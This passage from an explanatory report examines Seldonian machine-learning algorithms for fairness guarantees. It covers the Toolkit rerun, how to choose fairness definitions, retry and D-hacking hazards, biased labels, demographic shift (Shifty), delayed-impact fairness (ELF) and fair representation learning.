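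### The rerun with newer software

Seldonian ML later repeated the experiment with the Seldonian Toolkit, which Hoag, Kostas and colleagues built so that software engineers could add provably safe and fair learning to their systems. The rerun used a logistic regression model, Fairlearn 0.7.0 instead of 0.2.0, and 50 trials per training size instead of 250. It included the quasi-Seldonian classifier but left out the Seldonian classifier and Fairness Constraints.

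The newer version of Fairlearn reached nearly optimal accuracy with almost any amount of data. In 2019 it had never reached optimal accuracy, so that earlier result seems to reflect an early version of the software rather than the method. But Fairlearn still violated the constraints, especially disparate impact, which it broke with high probability at most training sizes. The quasi-Seldonian classifier was the only one that always satisfied the constraints, but it needed the most data, both to return a model and to reach its best accuracy.

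The rerun kept the Fairlearn tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and even 0.1 leaves no margin for error on demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues' method compares each group's positive rate with the overall rate, not with the other group's. If the groups are equally large, a tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows their positive rates to differ by 0.2, which is exactly the rerun's limit. A classifier that uses its full tolerance will then exceed the limit on new data about half the time.

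Fifty trials are also too few to confirm a failure rate below 5%, because an algorithm that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing 50 independent trials without a failure.

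## Choosing a fairness definition, and what the choice leaves uncovered

Besides the data, the user of a Seldonian algorithm must supply a definition of unfairness, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The definition is the hardest to choose because it determines which groups the algorithm compares and what it compares them on. Thomas and colleagues list thirteen definitions for classification that a Seldonian algorithm could enforce, and UMass Amherst refers readers to a video that covers 21.

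Thomas and colleagues let the user choose the definition because no single one suits every use. They add that people may not use a fair learning algorithm if its guarantee doesn't match their goals. In a lecture in autumn 2025, Thomas said that every system for making decisions is unfair from some perspective, so society has to agree which definition takes precedence in each important use. Such an agreement would remove some of the user's freedom. Under the 2019 framework, a university could pick whichever definition was most convenient, and the algorithm would enforce it as reliably as one that the public had agreed on.

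### Equal errors or equal predictions

UMass Amherst mentions that a user might want similar average predictions for women and men rather than similar average errors. These aims conflict on the student data because women earned higher grades. According to Thomas's lecture, the average predictions are about 3.0 for women and 2.6 for men once the average errors are equal.

The gap in predictions equals the gap in errors plus the gap in grades, which is about 0.4 if we measure each gap as women minus men. Keeping the gap in errors within 0.05 of zero therefore forces the predictions to differ by at least 0.35. The same formula shows what the models in the regression experiment did to predictions, assuming that QNDLR's remaining gap in errors still disfavoured women:

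| Model | Gap in errors | Gap in predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear regression | −0.28 | 0.12 |
| QNDLR | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| Any model with equal predictions | −0.40 | 0 |

Ordinary regression is unfair to women when judged by its errors, but its predictions already favour them slightly, and QNDLR roughly triples that advantage. Suppose a university shortlists everyone with a predicted average of at least 3.0, and predictions within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the mean prediction is 3.0 for women and 2.6 for men, the shortlist includes half of the women and about 9% of the men. The ratio of those rates is 0.18, far below the 0.8 minimum under the disparate impact rule.

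Accuracy alone can't determine which definition to use. For a linear model, both definitions limit the gap between women's and men's average predicted grades, but equal errors require a gap near 0.4 and equal predictions require one near zero. Ordinary regression produces a gap of about 0.12, so equalising predictions would reduce accuracy less than equalising errors. But a user who chose equal predictions for that reason, again with a tolerance of 0.05, would get a model that underpredicts women's grades by about 0.35 points relative to men's.

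A user can also require both gaps to be small, but on the student data the two tolerances must add up to at least 0.4, so setting each to 0.05 is impossible. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about their simulated job applicants, where a line with slope s produces a gap of 2s in predictions and 2s − 2 in errors, so the tolerances must add up to at least 2.

The algorithm should return NSF for such a demand. If the user writes both limits as a single g, every model is unfair, and the chance of getting one is at most δ. If the user enters them as two constraints with δ = 0.05 each, the chance is at most 10%, because every model breaks at least one of them. Giving everyone the same prediction satisfies the five classification definitions but not these two limits, because it closes the gap in predictions but leaves a gap of −0.4 in errors.

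A Seldonian algorithm returns NSF both when the fairness limits are impossible to meet and when there is too little data. With enough extra students, the regression algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality could return a model, but no amount of data would help the user who wants both gaps within 0.05. One way to tell the cases apart is to search for a model that meets the limits on D₁, the data for candidate selection. If no model comes close, more data probably won't help. This search doesn't use the safety data.

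For users with too little data, Thomas and colleagues tentatively suggest a much weaker standard. The algorithm could return a model as long as a third party couldn't use the same data to show with high confidence that the model is unfair. This reverses the burden of proof. With data on very few students, almost any model would qualify, and Thomas and colleagues say that such variants don't provide satisfying guarantees.

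### Trying again until something passes

A user who gets NSF may want to try another definition or a new split of the data. The limit of kδ for k runs on new data also applies to retries on the same data, as long as the user learns nothing from a failed run except that it failed. Five tries at δ = 0.05 therefore have up to a 25% chance of returning a model that breaks its constraint. If the tries were independent, the limit would be about 23%.

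If a user adjusts the next model to suit the gaps measured in D₂, D₂ becomes part of candidate selection and even the 25% limit no longer applies. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, which Thomas co-wrote, rules out testing a second candidate after one fails, because of this kind of problem, known as multiple comparisons.

If the user keeps the same candidate and upper bound and raises the tolerance ε until it is at least as large as the bound, the chance of a false pass is still at most δ. This is because a false pass at any tolerance requires the true gap to exceed the bound, which happens with probability at most δ. But an ordinary rerun with a larger ε also selects a new candidate, so it counts as another try.

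A user who plans the tries in advance can divide δ among them. Five tries at δ = 0.01 keep the total at 5%. The t-test's margin would widen modestly, from about 0.017 to 0.022 in the earlier illustration with 17,000 pairs of students.

Black, Gillis and Hall describe a related hazard in *D-Hacking* (2024). They use the term for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data in many ways and report only the significant results. They trained four types of classifier on Boston mortgage data, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in positive rates between women and men, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.08 percentage points, while the other three averaged between 9 and 11. But on its best split its gap was 6.74 points, the smallest of the four, so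 reporting only that split would make the type of model that was least fair on average look like the fairest.

This supports the worry about retries only by analogy, because Black and colleagues varied the split and the model, not the definition, and their comparison had no safety test. A margin for sampling error would have made a lucky split less likely to pass, but trying ten splits would still have raised the chance that at least one passed.

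They recommend that developers document every analysis and register their planned fairness tests in advance. For a Seldonian algorithm, registration would fix the number of tries, which the user needs to know to divide δ correctly. It would also prevent developers from choosing a fairness definition to suit an existing model, which no value of δ can prevent. For example, ordinary regression on the student data would probably pass a test that allowed predictions to differ by 0.2, so a university that wanted to keep its model could adopt that definition after the fact. The guarantee would be statistically valid even though the university had chosen the definition only to justify the model.

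### Biased grades and misleading error rates

The discrimination statistic measures prediction error against recorded grades, which may themselves be biased. Suppose teachers mark women's work 0.1 points lower than it deserves and mark men's work correctly. A model with a measured gap of zero then underpredicts what women deserve by 0.1 points relative to men. If the measured gap is within 0.05 of zero, the gap relative to deserved grades lies between −0.15 and −0.05. The safety test can't detect this because the grades in D₂ have the same bias, and more data would only make the estimate of the measured gap more precise.

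A user who knew the size of the bias could build a correction into g, but finding that size would take evidence from outside the data set, such as a blind re-marking of a sample. A limit on the gap in predictions avoids part of the problem, because measuring that gap doesn't require grades. But the model would still learn to predict biased grades, and the definition would count any real difference in achievement as unfair.

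Equal error rates can also be a misleading test of fairness when the grades are accurate. Suppose half of the women have a 90% chance of reaching a 3.0 average and half have a 30% chance, while half of the men have a 60% chance and half have a 30% chance. A classifier is given these probabilities and predicts success for anyone above 50%. Out of 100 women, 40 will fall short of 3.0, and 5 of those 40 will have been predicted to succeed, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Out of 100 men, 55 will fall short, and 20 of those 55 will have been predicted to succeed, a false positive rate of 36%.

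The gap of 24 percentage points exceeds the student experiment's 20-point limit for predictive equality, even though the classifier applies the same cut-off to everyone and estimates everyone's chances correctly. To meet the limit, it would have to predict failure for some men with a 60% chance of success, or success for some women with a 30% chance. The gap reflects how the chances are distributed within each group, so it can't by itself show that a classifier treats similar students differently.

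Letting users choose the fairness definition helps here, since a user who finds error rates misleading can choose a different one. But the user has to notice the problem first, because a Seldonian algorithm would enforce predictive equality in this example without any sign that the definition was a poor fit.

### When new applicants differ from past students

The guarantee also depends on future applicants coming from the same population as the training data. Black and colleagues trained classifiers on mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on data from a more rural part of the region. For logistic regression, the gap in positive rates between women and men rose from 8.69 to 30.63 percentage points. The gap also rose for the other three types of model, and for all four when the researchers trained them on income data from California and tested them on data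 from Tennessee.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian design to cases where the proportions of groups defined by a single attribute, such as race, change after training. Its algorithms, called Shifty, assume that everything else stays the same within each racial group, including how exam scores relate to grades. The user specifies the new proportions, or a range for each group's share, and the algorithms need no data from the new population.

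The mix of students can determine whether a model meets a fairness limit. Suppose the positive rates of women and men differ by 0.05 among 90% of students and by 0.30, in the same direction, among a minority of 10%. If the minority makes up the same share of women as of men, the overall gap is 0.075, which is within a limit of 0.15. If the minority grows to half of each sex, the gap becomes 0.175 and the same model breaks the limit.

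Shifty's safety test weights each student by how much more or less common such students will become. In this example, minority students get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average estimates the gap in the new population, and the test adds its usual margin. If the user gives a range instead of an exact mix, the algorithm searches the range for the mix with the highest bound and returns the model only if it passes the test for that mix. Weighting widens the margin because a few students with large weights dominate the average. With these weights, the estimate is about as precise as one from an unweighted sample with roughly 36% as many students.

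Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the same 43,303 student records as the 2019 experiments, again predicting who reaches a 3.0 average. They measured fairness by sex and let the racial mix shift. They also used US census records of 48,842 people, where they measured fairness by race and let the mix of sexes shift. They used disparate impact and demographic parity as constraints, and the methods they compared with Shifty included ordinary Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

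They report that models from earlier methods sometimes broke the constraints after the shift, while Shifty's models did not. Shifty rarely returned NSF, and with enough data it was as accurate as methods without a guarantee. Giguere's dissertation gives a less favourable account of how much accuracy Shifty loses and how much data it needs.

Giguere and colleagues created the shifts by resampling a fixed set of records, so their assumption held by design. This is the right way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real changes in a student population take this form. If a university changed its entrance exam or its grading standards, the relation between scores and grades would change within each group, and Shifty's guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also wouldn't apply if the true mix fell outside the user's range.

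### Harm after the decision

A model can satisfy a fairness definition when it makes its predictions and still leave a group worse off later. For example, a bank might approve loans at equal rates across groups, but the loans might reduce one group's savings. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a Seldonian classification algorithm that limits this kind of harm.

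ELF needs records of what happened to people after an earlier model made predictions about them, such as their savings rate two years later. To estimate what outcomes a new model would have caused, it weights each recorded outcome by the new model's probability of making the same prediction, divided by the old model's. If the old model gave someone a positive prediction with probability 0.5 and the new one would with probability 0.9, the outcome gets a weight of 1.8. This only works if the old model had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make.

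Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, predicting who would have a full-time job after leaving. The new model had to leave both Black and White people at least as well off, on average, as the old one did, with δ = 0.1 for each group. In 500 trials per training size, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for methods that did not account for later effects. With 4,096 records, it returned a model 91% of the time.

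The later effects in this test were synthetic. In the main experiment, Weber and colleagues defined a person's outcome as 0.9 times the prediction plus random noise. A group therefore did better on average if it got more positive predictions, so the constraint amounted to not lowering either group's rate of positive predictions. The result is good evidence that the weighting and the safety test work, but it is little evidence about real harms, which may depend on predictions in more complicated ways. ELF also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the data were collected, which is less likely when the outcomes take years to observe.

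### When others build on the output

An organisation may also share its data with others who train their own models. It can first convert each record into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the record for many prediction tasks. The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (October 2025) aims to limit the gap in positive rates for every classifier anyone could train on the representation.

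The method tests an approximation of the worst future classifier, because no one can test them all. It trains an adversary to predict each person's protected attribute from the representation. With two groups, the gap in positive rates equals the absolute value of the covariance between predictions and group membership, divided by the variance of group membership, so the classifier with the largest gap is the one whose predictions covary most strongly with the protected attribute. The safety test compares the adversary's gap with ε.

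The experiments used two census data sets and one of health records, not the student data. With δ = 0.1 and 20 trials per setting, the method kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of trials and returned a representation in at least 90%. Each of the six earlier methods either exceeded ε in at least 10% of trials in some settings or predicted less accurately. With only 20 trials, however, an algorithm with a true failure rate of 20% would still have about a 21% chance of failing no more than twice. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary. If someone later trained a better one, its gap could exceed ε even though the representation had passed the test.

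The method can limit the gap in positive rates before the task is known, because measuring that gap doesn't require the true outcomes. But setting the limit in advance also takes the choice of fairness definition away from later users. For example, if a university released its student records in this form with a small ε, no one could use them to equalise average errors for an outcome that women reach much more often than men.
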